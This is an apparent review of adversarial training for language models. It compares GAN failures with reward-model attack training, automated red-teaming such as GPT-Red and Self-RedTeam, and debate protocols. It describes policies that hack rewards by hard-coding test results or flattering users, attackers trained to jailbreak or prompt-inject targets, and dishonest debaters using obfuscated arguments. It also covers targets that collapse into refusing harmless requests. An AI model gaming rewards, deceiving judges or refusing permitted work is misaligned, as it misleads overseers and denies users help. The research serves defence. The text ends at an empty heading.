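Adv-RM attacks a frozen reward model and retrains it afterwards. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) updates the attacker and the reward model in the same run, which is closer to a GAN. A process reward model judges each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. The paper's method, APRM, trains a generator to turn a correct step from a maths solution into a plausible but wrong one. The generator earns 1 if the reward model accepts the wrong step, 0 if the reward model rejects it, and −1 if the step is still correct. The reward model earns 1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one.

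Both players start from the same 8-billion-parameter model and take turns, with five updates each. Half of the reward model's examples are correct steps, and the other half are errors from current and past versions of the generator. The generator's errors became subtler during training. In a problem about dice, it first miscounted the odd faces. Later it averaged two probabilities that needed different weights, but its other calculations were correct.

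To limit cycling, Juneja and colleagues use optimistic gradient updates. If z holds the parameters of both players, F(z) their gradients and η the learning rate, the rule is

z_{t+1} = z_t − η(2F(z_t) − F(z_{t−1}))

The rule estimates the next gradient by adding the most recent change in the gradient to its current value. In the Dirac-GAN described earlier, ordinary simultaneous updates spiral outwards, but 100 optimistic updates with a learning rate of 0.1 reduce the distance from equilibrium by about 40%.

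APRM also rewards each player for varied output and penalises it for moving away from its starting model. Juneja and colleagues argue that these terms make the updates converge to a Nash equilibrium at a linear rate, meaning the error shrinks by a constant factor at each step. But the theorem concerns idealised policies, and they say they do not claim to find the equilibrium with real networks.

The argument also relies on a faulty inference, that the whole game is well behaved because each player's objective is well behaved when the other player stays fixed. This does not follow when the rewards aren't exact opposites, as in APRM. Suppose one player chooses x and earns xy − 0.005x², while the other chooses y and earns xy − 0.005y². Each objective curves downwards in the player's own choice. But if both start at 1, raising either choice gives the other player more reason to raise theirs,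 and they move away from the game's only equilibrium, x = y = 0.

According to a second theorem, the generator can't suffer mode collapse, because every possible output keeps a probability above zero. This guarantee is very weak. Suppose two errors are equally natural, but one always fools the reward model and the other never does. With the paper's settings, the ideal generator would produce the first about 5 × 10^21 (e^50) times as often as the second.

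Juneja and colleagues used their reward model, APRM, to guide four language models on five sets of maths problems. They report an average gain of 3.4 percentage points over the best earlier process reward model, although the gains calculated from their individual scores average only 2.3. APRM was slightly worse than the earlier model on problems like those in the training data. Its largest gain, about 5 points, was on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems. Stabilising the game mattered, because in a separate test removing the optimistic updates lowered the score by 6 points and removing the reward for variety lowered it by 4.

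APRM also worked as a reward for reinforcement learning. A 12-billion-parameter model trained with it scored 86.8% on a standard maths test, compared with 83.0% with the earlier process reward model and 80.0% with a reward based only on correct final answers. The APRM reward still included a check on the final answer, which would have limited reward hacking. Juneja and colleagues conclude that researchers need to understand large-scale training better and develop more stable algorithms.

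Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, directly address the balance between the players. They freeze the reward model and train two other networks. A "Hacker" is rewarded for writing answers that score highly and for evading an "Auditor", which learns to recognise exploits from the reward model's internal activations. They then train an ordinary policy on the reward model's score multiplied by a power of the Auditor's confidence that the answer is genuine, a combination similar to VARL's.

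Beigi and colleagues warn that the Auditor could overpower the Hacker. Their remedies are almost the same as those in RAL: an update gate, a store of past exploits and an averaged Auditor.

They varied these settings and measured how often the final policy cheated on programming tasks, for example by hard-coding the expected test results:

| Training setup | Share of answers that cheat |
|---|---|
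| No defence | 56.9% |
| Full method | 18.4% |
| Auditor updates more often | 24.1% |
| Auditor updates less often | 22.2% |
| Store of exploits one quarter the size | 25.0% |
| No initial period of fixed turns | 25.5% |

Updating the Auditor too often or too rarely made the defence worse, as the GAN comparison predicts. But the damage was modest, and even the worst of these settings prevented more than half of the cheating.

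### Which GAN failures appeared?

| Study | Sparse rewards | Overpowering | Mode collapse | Cycling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bukharin and colleagues | Prevented by graded rewards | Attacks failed after two rounds, which ended training | Suspected, not measured | Not measured; old attacks stay in the data |
| Juneja and colleagues | Not measured | Not measured; players take equal turns | Not measured; reward for variety | Not measured; optimistic updates and past errors |
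| Tamber and colleagues | Does not arise | Does not arise | Does not arise | Does not arise |
| Beigi and colleagues | Not measured; rewards are graded | Limited by restricting the Auditor's updates | Not measured | Not measured; larger store of exploits helped |

The failures do not arise for Tamber and colleagues because their attacks are fixed procedures, with no second player to train.

Sparsity has caused so little trouble probably mainly because rewards are graded. An Adv-RM attacker that misses the threshold still gets a higher reward the closer it comes. APRM's generator has only three possible rewards, and it would learn nothing from a batch in which the reward model caught every error. Larger generators helped APRM more than larger reward models did, and this may be because weak generators sooner run out of errors that the reward model misses. Juneja and colleagues instead attribute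 the difference to the wider range of errors that larger generators produce.

It is unclear whether Adv-RM's attacks finally failed because the reward model had few errors left or because the attacker couldn't find them. Adding more than about 1,000 attacks made the final policy worse, and Bukharin and colleagues suspect the attacks weren't varied enough. That favours the second explanation, as does KataGo's continued vulnerability to new adversaries.

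### An attacker finds only what its test can recognise

Adv-RM's attacker gets little reward for finding a mistake that both reward models make. Models trained on the same data are likely to share mistakes. For instance, people often prefer answers that agree with them, so any reward model trained on their choices may reward flattery.

Beigi and colleagues tested for this kind of flattery by measuring how often a policy gave in when a user disputed a correct answer. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the rate from 34% to 68%. Adv-RM brought it down to 48%, and the Auditor to 36%. They attribute Adv-RM's higher rate to biases that its two reward models share. When they retrained the reward model on their own Hacker's answers instead, the rate was 43%, so a better error test explains part of the difference between Adv-RM and the Auditor.

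They attribute the rest to the Auditor's continuous checking, but the Auditor is frozen during policy training too. A more likely reason is its access to the reward model's activations. Among answers with equally high scores, the Auditor distinguished genuine ones from exploits better than GPT-4, which had only the text.

The Auditor learns to flag answers that score higher than the human-preferred answer and differ from the rejected one in an unusual direction, as measured in the reward model's activations. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that it could miss exploits in the usual direction and exploits that come from faults in the human preferences. Auditors trained on flattery or excessive length also detected cheating on programming tasks only slightly better than chance.

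APRM uses a rule-based program to compare the generator's step with the original step from a correct solution, checking the algebra, numbers, units and conditions of any theorem. It accepts only fairly small changes, so a solution that takes a completely wrong approach can't become a training example. This test is more trustworthy than disagreement between reward models, but it works only where reference solutions exist.

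Even a suitable check doesn't guarantee that the attacker will find an error. APRM's reward model accepted a solution that applied the alternating series test to a series whose terms did not alternate. The rules include a check for this kind of mistake, but Juneja and colleagues think the generator had difficulty producing examples of it.

Tamber and colleagues use an even simpler test: inserting an irrelevant sentence or a typing error should never raise a score. The test needs no labels and is almost always right, but it can't detect a reward model that gives higher scores to flattery or confident falsehoods. Training against one family of attacks often gave little protection against another, especially in the search models.

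The most reliable tests therefore cover the narrowest range of errors. Human judgement covers more, but people make mistakes. For example, Gao and colleagues describe a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball.

### Updating the reward during policy training

Retraining a reward model before policy training can't cover every output the policy will produce. Several recent methods therefore update the reward model as the policy changes, and they differ mainly in where the new labels come from.

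*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) retrains the reward model without new labels, giving more weight to existing comparisons that resemble the current policy's answers. This delays the point at which learning stalls, but it can't supply information about answers unlike any that people have compared.

*The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) describes a method that updates the reward model at every step. The reward model uses its own scores to sort the policy's latest answers into good and bad, drops the ambiguous ones and trains on the rest. If it confidently overrated an answer, it would then train on that answer as a good example. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that rewards generated entirely by the model often fail, and that human preference data remain necessary.

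Fresh preference data do not guarantee stability either. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) reports that earlier algorithms that collected new comparisons during training dropped sharply in performance after some number of batches.

Baldo and colleagues' method, Dynalize, leaves the reward model unchanged and adjusts the penalties applied alongside it. Every five updates, a separate language model reads 32 of the policy's answers and looks for undesirable behaviours that the reward model seems to encourage. It can add one penalty each time, and another model applies the penalties to every answer. A penalty lapses when the policy stops showing the behaviour.

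| Training | Counselling, best | Counselling, final | Stories, best | Stories, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| With changing penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

Both rows use the same reward model, so this is a cleaner comparison than the one between RAL's frozen and co-trained judges. The penalties reduced the collapse, but only for habits the language model had identified. Replies beginning with "Okay" spread as quickly as before until a penalty covered them. Baldo and colleagues also retrained the reward model on all the habits they had discovered, and the policy still learned to exploit it.

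Dynalize avoids overpowering because the model that writes the penalties is not being trained. It could still fall behind a policy that develops new habits faster than one every five updates. Cycling is also possible because penalties can lapse, although the most common habits never disappeared completely, so their penalties stayed in force.

*MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a similar safeguard for training a language model to act as an agent. The developers regularly audit for new shortcuts, and a grader sets the reward for any confirmed hack to zero. Confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of attempts throughout training, but this figure excludes any hack the grader failed to recognise.

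## Does training an attacker against a target model show the same failures?

Attack training clearly reproduces one failure of text GANs, mode collapse. Attackers rewarded only for success settle on a few kinds of attack. Training against a target that keeps learning delays this, and training against many different targets seems to help more. Sparse rewards and one-sided games also occur, but researchers have mostly overcome them by starting with a capable attacker. Collapse does more harm here than in text generation, because a target can look robust when its attacker has stopped trying new kinds of attack. Trained targets resist familiar attacks well but often fail against unfamiliar ones.

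### Early attackers repeated themselves

Attack training automates red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its faults before outsiders do.

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) trained only the attacker, against a chatbot with 280 billion parameters. The attacker started from the same underlying model as the chatbot, and a smaller classifier estimated whether each of the chatbot's replies was offensive. Before training, the attacker wrote half a million questions, and 3.7% of them drew offensive replies. Reinforcement learning raised the rate above 40%, but 78% of the questions then contained the same word.

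This happened even though Perez and colleagues penalised the attacker for moving away from its starting model, to stop it from collapsing onto one question. The most successful attacker had the weakest of the three penalties they tried. With the strongest, the questions were about as effective and as varied as those written by paid human testers. Changing the penalty traded variety against success, as changing the temperature did in the text GAN experiments.

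The target never changed, so collapse was the attacker's best response, as it is for a generator trained against a frozen discriminator. Later systems also update the target, which should stop a repeated attack from working.

### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

GPT-Red is the largest published experiment of this kind. Wallace and colleagues started from GPT-5.5 and used about as much computation as OpenAI spends on reinforcement learning for one of its recent production models. Each round of training has six steps:

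1. Choose a task, such as browsing the web or writing code, and one of several target models to carry it out. Give the attacker a goal, such as making the target leak simulated private data.
2. Choose the one place where the attacker may write, typically the result of a tool that the target uses.
3. Let the attacker draft an attack, test it on the target, read the response and revise. These test runs are not used to train the target.
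4. Check that the submitted attack is valid. An invalid attack earns nothing.
5. Insert the attack and let the target continue its task from that point.
6. Reward the attacker if it achieved its goal, and the target if it resisted and finished its task. Then update both.

Without the check in step 4, the attacker could win by changing parts of the task that no outsider could reach. Programs and language models check that each attack stays in its permitted place, and sometimes that it keeps to a set format or length. Other rules apply to jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get help that a model should refuse. A jailbreak is invalid if it already contains the forbidden material, because the target's answer would then reveal nothing new.

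The attackers still found errors in the scoring. In some tasks, a program decided whether the target had broken a rule, and attackers often created ambiguous cases in which a reasonable reply counted as a violation. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem with a language model as the judge. The attackers commonly answered the harmful request themselves instead of writing a prompt for the target, so the researchers set the reward for this to zero. They also gave the target no reward for replying to English requests in another script, because such replies could have fooled the judge.

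These cases fit the prediction that players will exploit a fixed judge's mistakes. A written rule can block a trick only after somebody has noticed it.

### One target or many?

In preliminary runs with a single target, Wallace and colleagues' attackers often collapsed onto a narrow class of attacks, even though the target was learning too. Adding more targets, especially ones that resisted different kinds of attack, made the attackers more varied. If one method works only on the first target and another only on the second, an attacker does best by learning both and identifying which target it faces.

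In one test, the attacker trained against nine frozen targets. The attacks it found for each target did not always work on the other eight, so it had learned to look for weaknesses specific to each target. Since none of the targets was learning, the variety in its attacks came from differences between the targets.

An attacker could pass this test with only one method for each target. Wallace and colleagues also saw strong variety among GPT-Red's attempts at the same task, but they judged this by reading the attacks, not by measuring it.

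They also tried training the attacker alone. The resulting attackers did well mainly against the target they had trained on and were more likely to collapse. Of the targets the researchers trained in different ways, those trained against a learning attacker became robust fastest and ended up most robust. Training against frozen attackers produced less robust targets, even when those attackers could test and revise their attacks.

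The attack success rate repeatedly fell as the target learned to resist one approach, then rose as the attacker found another. To check for forgetting, Wallace and colleagues saved versions of both players throughout a smaller run and matched attackers against targets from earlier and later stages. Later attackers were almost always better against targets from every stage. If the players had been cycling, later attackers would have lost some of their ability to beat early targets. The comparison covers only one type of task, and it tests for forgetting more directly in the attacker than in the target.

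*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar advantage for self-play. In the paper's system, Self-RedTeam, one model plays both attacker and target. It rewrites a harmful or harmless request as the attacker, then answers the rewritten request as the target without seeing the attacker's reasoning. A frozen classifier then judges the exchange.

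They compared self-play with training an attacker against a frozen target, using another language model to sort the attacks into 35 tactics. A single tactic made up 86.3% of the attacks with the frozen target, while no tactic exceeded 30% with self-play. The effective number of tactics was 1.9 with the frozen target and 4.6 with self-play. The attacker trained against the frozen target also preserved the original intent in only about 60% of the requests it rewrote.

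### Does a learning target prevent collapse?

Self-play's advantage might come from having a target that learns or from something else in the design. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, studied a simpler system in which two separate models learn and the attacker's only reward is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. In each attack round, the 14-billion-parameter attacker writes 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful requests.

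Tava measures variety with embeddings, which place attacks with similar meanings close together. Let d_b(u) be the average distance between attacks written for request b after u updates. The share of the original variety that remains is

ADR(u) = Σ_b d_b(u) / Σ_b d_b(0)

In three runs, this share ended between 0.61 and 0.63, a loss of 37% to 39%. Meanwhile, the success rate of the attacker's first attempt at each request rose from at most 4% to between 58% and 85%. In two of the runs, variety increased before it fell.

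A follow-up, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026), compared a learning target with a frozen one:

| Training | Variety after 12 attacker updates | Variety after 24 updates | Attacks that succeed after 24 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target learns | 0.89 | 0.55 | 84% |
| Target frozen | 0.50 | 0.52 | 67% |
| Target learns, attacker's learning rate halved | 1.00 | 0.71 | 53% |

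After 12 updates, halfway through the experiment, training the target alongside the attacker seemed to have preserved most of the variety. Stopping there would have suggested that co-training largely prevents collapse, but by the end it made no clear difference.

Halving the attacker's learning rate mainly delayed both success and collapse, which made this change appear to help as well. When Tava compared versions of the attackers with similar success rates, between 40% and 60%, the slower attacker was less varied than the faster one facing a learning target. Low learning rates similarly made text GANs look better than they were, by keeping them close to their starting point.

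Each row of the table comes from one run, and chance differences were large early on. The first two runs had identical settings until the first target update, but their variety already differed by then (0.92 versus 1.07). The target took only about 12 small training steps at each update, so a faster-learning target might have preserved more variety.

These results don't necessarily contradict those of Liu and colleagues, because the target's learning was only one of several differences that could explain the variety of Self-RedTeam's attacks. Self-RedTeam also drew on 26,000 requests instead of 96, and rewarded the attacker for keeping each request's intent. Its private reasoning mattered too, because self-play without it produced the least varied attacks.

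Tava's records suggest that collapse starts with the reward. In all 72 attacker updates of the three earlier runs, the successful attacks were more alike than the full set of attacks. In the follow-up, an attack that closely resembled an earlier success was 13 to 14 percentage points more likely to succeed, at least during the first half of training. Training on success therefore moves the attacker towards attacks that are already similar. By the end of the run in which the target was also learning, more than 80% of the attacks began with the same four words.

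Some of the measured loss of variety may come from the attacks growing longer, because longer texts tend to lie closer together in the embedding space. Adjusting for length raises the final figures from 0.55 to 0.68, from 0.52 to 0.57, and from 0.71 to 0.84.

### Rewarding variety directly

If an attacker collapses because it is rewarded only for success, the obvious remedy is to reward variety too. *Explore, Establish, Exploit* (2023) tested this by removing the variety reward from its attacker, which then collapsed onto a very narrow set of prompts. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) rewarded attacks that differed from past attempts, and the attacks became more varied while remaining effective.

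*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) found that attackers trained only for success produced slightly less varied successful attacks than the untrained model did. Adding a reward for variety sometimes made the attacks more varied and the attackers more successful at unfamiliar goals. But it also made training less stable, and some runs collapsed and produced very poor attackers.

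The reward also has to measure the right kind of variety. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two methods that stop a model's next-token predictions from becoming too certain. One improved variety slightly but was hard to tune, and the other left the dominant strategy unchanged. An attacker can choose less predictable words and still use the same approach. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest rewarding new strategies instead. Caccia and colleagues had already found that sampling at a higher temperature during training didn't make text GANs more varied.

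The evidence supports the prediction that varying the targets or directly rewarding variety will help more than further training against one target. But it comes from separate experiments, so it doesn't show which of the two works better.

### Keeping the players balanced

Policy gradients trained capable attackers in all these systems, as predicted, although some attackers had very little to learn from at first. At the start of Tava's three runs, only about 4% of attacks succeeded, and 39% of groups contained both a success and a failure. By the end, about 40% of attacks succeeded and 89% of groups contained both. The training signal became less sparse as the attacker improved, without any additional reward.

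Bullwinkel and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter reasoning model to attack GPT-4.1. At first it almost never succeeded, partly because it often identified its task as an attack and did not fully attempt it. They therefore added graded rewards for a well-formed prompt and for focused reasoning, available even when the attack failed. After training, the attacker succeeded on 79% of held-out requests from one benchmark.

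Training an attacker against a target can also become one-sided. When Bullwinkel and colleagues started both from ordinary models, the target dominated, because resisting weak attacks is easier than inventing strong ones. They solved this by training the attacker alone before training the two together.

Without that preparation, the final target was less safe. Jailbreaks from one outside collection succeeded 32% of the time on average, instead of 22%, although the three unprepared runs varied widely. In a separate comparison on the same collection, the target failed 21% of the time after training against a 14-billion-parameter attacker and 32% of the time after training against a 7-billion-parameter one. A target that defeats its attacker too easily therefore learns less, even though it is the model researchers want to keep.

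Skipping the preparation did less damage than in text GANs. Training stayed stable, and the target still became much safer than the original model. This may be because an ordinary language model can already write some successful attacks.

The roles in Self-RedTeam were unequal even though they shared weights. The target started out weaker but steadily improved, and the attacker's success declined. Liu and colleagues also had to normalise the rewards separately for each role so that one model could learn from both. These results fit the comparison with Go less well than they fit the prediction that unequal roles need adjustment. But successful safety training should also reduce the attacker's success, so the win rate alone is not enough to decide between the two.

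### Refusing everything

The target model can also collapse into refusing every request. It then never gives a harmful answer, so it wins any game that rewards only safety.

Even a theoretical guarantee of safety allows this outcome. Liu and colleagues describe their basic game as

min_A max_T E[r(x, y)]

Here the attacker A chooses a prompt x, the target T gives an answer y, and a reward model scores the exchange from −1 to 1. A plain refusal scores 0. The target can always refuse, so its average score at a Nash equilibrium can't be below 0. If any prompt led to a negative score, the attacker would do better by switching to it. At equilibrium, the target's answer to every prompt therefore scores at least 0, which means the reward model counts it as safe.

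But a target that refuses everything also scores at least 0 on every prompt. Suppose refusal is the best possible answer to one prompt. If the attacker always sends that prompt and the target always refuses, neither can gain by changing, so this is also an equilibrium. The theorem applies only if training reaches an equilibrium, and even then it guarantees only that the target's answers are safe as scored by the reward model, not that they are useful.

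Real training can come close to this result. When Liu and colleagues applied latent adversarial training, an existing method, to a version of Llama 3.1, the model almost stopped giving harmful answers. But the share of requests it answered on XSTest, a benchmark of safe requests that resemble harmful ones, fell from 92% to 0.4%.

In Self-RedTeam, the target can lose by refusing. Half of the original requests are harmless, and the attacker also scores if it tricks the target into refusing one of them. The attacker earns a separate reward for keeping harmless requests harmless, so the target continues to see both harmful and harmless requests.

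For the 14-billion-parameter model, self-play training reduced the success rate of one collection of jailbreaks from 74% to 37%. Training the same model on a fixed set of attacks reduced it only to 51%. The self-play model still answered 96% of the harmless requests in XSTest, about the same as before.

Self-play alone had reduced the jailbreak rate further, to 27%, but it made the model much worse at ordinary conversation. Liu and colleagues restored that ability by mixing in likelihood training on the original model's own answers, though this undid some of the safety gain.

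Bullwinkel and colleagues cite less favourable results for Self-RedTeam on a 7-billion-parameter model, from tests by the developers of AdvGame, a competing method. Self-RedTeam lowered the share of harmless XSTest requests the model answered from 95.6% to 82.8%, whereas Liu and colleagues reported a slight rise. It reduced attack success on HarmBench, a standard safety test, only from 18.8% to 16.8%. The two groups may have tested different versions of the model, but the disagreement makes the size of the benefit uncertain.

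Bullwinkel and colleagues also reward their target for helpful answers to harmless requests. Their trained targets answered about as many XSTest requests as the original model, but fewer harmless requests written to resemble jailbreaks. The original model answered 99.2% of these, the target trained against the weaker attacker answered 95.6%, and the target trained against the stronger attacker answered 88.8%.

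OpenAI reports that training GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks left its ordinary capabilities unaffected, and concludes that the gains did not come from refusing legitimate requests, but it gives no figures. OpenAI later reported that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, handled unsafe requests better than GPT-5.6 and refused fewer harmless ones. That comparison covers all of each model's training, so it doesn't isolate the effect of attack training, but it shows that a newer model can be safer without refusing more harmless requests.

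### How measured robustness can mislead

Anyone who reads a few samples from a collapsed text GAN can see the repetition. In attack training, however, the product is the target model, and its answers don't show that the attacker has stopped trying new kinds of attacks.

Suppose ten equally common kinds of attack each succeed 30% of the time. The attacker comes to use only two of them, and the target learns to resist both completely. The success rate measured in training falls from 30% to zero, but the average across all ten kinds falls only to 24%.

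Several trained targets show such a gap. The model that Liu and colleagues trained on a fixed set of attacks soon became almost perfectly safe in training, but generalised poorly to other tests. Bullwinkel and colleagues' best target failed on 4.7% of HarmBench attacks but 24% of an older collection of public jailbreaks. They suggest that their attacker's narrow range may be the reason. Attackers that adapt over several turns of conversation still succeeded against Self-RedTeam's targets 62% to 80% of the time, down from 76% to 88% before training.

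Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, explain the gap using the same objective as Mądry and colleagues' training for image classifiers, which averages the worst-case loss over many examples. That average should cover the full distribution of natural prompts and responses, but in practice researchers can average only over their training prompts. A better search for harmful changes to those prompts can't make up for kinds of prompt missing from the training data.

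To test this, Hu and colleagues used a diffusion language model, which can generate a prompt to fit a given answer. They had it write natural-looking prompts likely to lead to harmful answers, and compared these with four standard attack methods. The results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model include the share of XSTest requests it answered:

| Training | Most successful standard attack | Generated natural prompts | Harmless requests answered |
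|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 99% | 98% | 66% |
| Continuous adversarial training | 13% | 88% | 46% |
| Mixture of attack types | 4% | 77% | 46% |
| Hu and colleagues' method | 8% | 32% | 46% |

In the two models tested, existing forms of adversarial training held every standard attack to a success rate of 15% or less, but the generated prompts still succeeded 75% to 94% of the time. These models were trained against calculated changes to their inputs, not against a learning attacker, so mode collapse can't explain their weakness. Any training that covers only some of the possible attacks can leave the same kind of gap.

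Hu and colleagues' own method adds generated prompts to the training data. Increasing the number of different prompts for each harmful request from one to 16 reduced the success rate of the generated attacks from 54% to 22%. Training on the 16 most effective prompts for each request stopped 78% of attacks, while training on the 16 least effective stopped only 39%. An attacker therefore needs to generate prompts that are both varied and effective.

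The improvement in the table probably overstates how well this method handles unfamiliar attacks, because the same diffusion model generated both the training and test prompts. The harmful requests were different, but the target had already been trained on that style of attack. With this method, too, the target answered fewer harmless requests.

The results for GPT-5.6 similarly depend on the test. OpenAI trained it on attacks from GPT-Red after GPT-Red's own training had finished, so GPT-5.6 learned from a fixed attacker, although that attacker had been trained through self-play.

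| Test of GPT-5.6 | Result |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red attacks it in held-out scenarios, testing and revising each attack | Fewer than 4% of attempts succeed |
| GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, written in the conversation itself | 0.05% succeed |
| Strong attacks and whole types of task withheld from training | It resists between 50% and 89% |
| Attacks written by people for a public competition | It resists all of them, after correction of one grading error |

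Wallace and colleagues made the held-out attacks in the third row deliberately hard. For one test, they trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. For others, they withheld whole datasets or all agentic coding, in which a model works on software using files and tools. The results show that protection carries over only in part to unfamiliar attacks and tasks, as predicted. Because the tests are so hard, the results don't estimate how often attacks succeed in ordinary use.

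Most of these tests also use GPT-Red as the attacker, so they could miss any kind of attack that GPT-Red never tried. Success against the human attacks is reassuring, but those contestants were much weaker than GPT-Red. Against the older GPT-5.1, GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for the contestants. The test that exposed KataGo's weaknesses was more demanding because researchers trained a new attacker against the finished program.

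Later OpenAI documents add little evidence of broader robustness. *GPT-5.6* (2026), a report on the versions released in August, gives GPT-5.6 a perfect score on known prompt injections. But one version of GPT-5.5 had already scored perfectly, so the test can no longer detect an improvement. GPT-5.6 did about as well as recent predecessors against jailbreaks that adapt over several turns.

OpenAI treats the jailbreak results as provisional, but they are what one would expect if protection against a kind of attack depends on how much training covered it. GPT-Red had trained less on jailbreaks and multi-turn conversations than on prompt injections. For jailbreaks, OpenAI also ran a separate automated search that used more than 700,000 GPU-hours before GPT-5.6's release, and it planned to continue automated attacks afterwards.

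## Does debate before a judge show the same failures?

Debate training has avoided some failures of text GANs, but it is very vulnerable to its fixed judge's mistakes. In an experiment at Google DeepMind, adding a critic greatly reduced a model's tendency to fool a weaker judge and slightly raised its accuracy. This worked only after the researchers limited the critiques' length, because without a limit the critic won almost every debate by exploiting the judge's preference for long answers. The researchers saw no clear cycling, but critics still learned to bluff when the judge was weak. The theory of debate doesn't rule this out, because it assumes a judge that can't be fooled about the last step of an argument.

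### What perfect play would achieve

Irving and colleagues proved a theorem about debaters that play perfectly. They replaced the human judge with a procedure H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. The range of questions H can settle depends on how much help it gets:

- With no help, it can settle only the questions it can answer by itself.
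- If one model, Alice, supplies evidence x, it can settle any question where acceptable evidence exists exactly when the answer is yes. Computer scientists call this class NP.
- If a second model, Bob, can reply with y, the answer is yes when Alice has some x that H accepts whatever Bob replies.
- If the number of turns can grow with the length of the question, it can settle everything in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

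Their example is counting primes. There are about 10^30 numbers with up to 100 binary digits, far too many to check one by one. Alice states how many primes there are in the whole range and in each half. If her total is wrong, at least one of the halves must be wrong too, so Bob picks that half and Alice splits it again. After 100 rounds only one number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime.

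To win this debate, Bob must always know which half is wrong. He does, because the theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power. It also assumes that researchers can choose a judge that suits the problem and never makes a mistake about the final number. Real debaters have limited computing power, and real judges make mistakes.

The theorem also does not show that training leads to perfect play. Irving and colleagues knew of no theory explaining why self-play should converge to it. They hoped that debaters close to perfect play would also be honest, but called this hope "far from a solid argument".

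"AI Safety via Debate" avoided the problem of training debaters in its own experiment by having them search for their moves. Two players took turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to the judge, an image classifier that saw nothing else. One argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, and both searched ahead with full access to the judge. The judge identified 59.4% of digits correctly from six random pixels. When the players chose the six pixels, the honest player won 88.9% of the time, but only 74.4% if the liar didn't have to name its digit in advance.

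The lies that succeeded were mostly about the digits 8 and 9. Irving and colleagues think this happened because the rules let players reveal only bright pixels. Had the rules allowed it, an honest player could have shown that a digit wasn't an 8 by revealing a dark pixel where an 8 would be bright. The judge therefore made systematic errors even when the players searched thoroughly.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

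*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported on debates between people about physics questions. The dishonest debater could often build an argument that both debaters knew was wrong, though neither could find the error. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a very large number. A quick test can prove that it is a product of smaller primes without revealing what they are. Suppose the dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factors below some number X, and also none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but reliably saying which would amount to factoring the number. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this example would fool a judge, because the honest debater could explain that factoring is much harder than the quick test. But in the physics debates they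 found obfuscated arguments that had no such giveaway.

The dishonest debater supports its answer with a claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. It then supports that claim the same way, and so on. If the resulting argument has 1,000 steps and one error, checking 20 steps at random will find the error only 2% of the time. A correct argument of the same length looks much the same to the judge, because a dishonest opponent can always insist that it contains an error.

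Equal ability doesn't prevent this form of overpowering, since one role has a far harder job than the other. This imbalance would also make rewards sparse. If an honest critic finds the error in one attempt in 1,000, fewer than 1% of groups of eight attempts would contain both a win and a loss to learn from.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that the original hope for debate had been too optimistic. When the debaters have limited computing power, a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough for a search to find any flaw, or so robust that it would take many flaws to make it wrong. Debate could still help people check arguments that are too long for them to manage alone, but those arguments might have to be small compared with the computation used in training.

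### Replacing objections with probabilities

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the second debater's task. Alice, the prover, still breaks her claim into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, gives each smaller claim a probability of being true instead of looking for the false one. Alice then picks one of these claims and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim.

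If Alice has hidden an error so well that neither player can find it, Bob can give her claims low probabilities, and she can't reliably show that any of those probabilities is unreasonable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob, with not much more computing power than Alice, can always find probabilities that she can't tell from the truth, so a dishonest Alice loses on average.

The protocol also rejects some correct arguments. Suppose an argument has 100 independent steps, all of which must be true. If each step has a 99.9% chance of being true, the conclusion has about a 90% chance. If Bob instead puts each step at 99%, the conclusion's chance drops to about 37%, and Alice would have to show that a difference of less than one percentage point is a mistake. The guarantee for an honest Alice therefore requires a stable argument, meaning that its conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes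 in these probabilities, though the guarantee against a dishonest Alice doesn't need this condition.

The first version of the paper defined stability using the probabilities of claims given other claims, which made its main theorem wrong. The revised version, from July 2026, uses the probability of each claim by itself. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think stability is a reasonable requirement when people are the judges, because human judgements are imprecise anyway.

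The order of play matters in debate, as it did for GANs. The proof constructs Bob's strategy by playing Alice against herself many times, which works only if her strategy is already fixed. The theorem therefore applies to a Bob who has fully adapted to Alice. It shows that a good reply exists and is computationally feasible, but it does not show whether a Bob who trains alongside Alice will learn it.

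### Google DeepMind's training experiment

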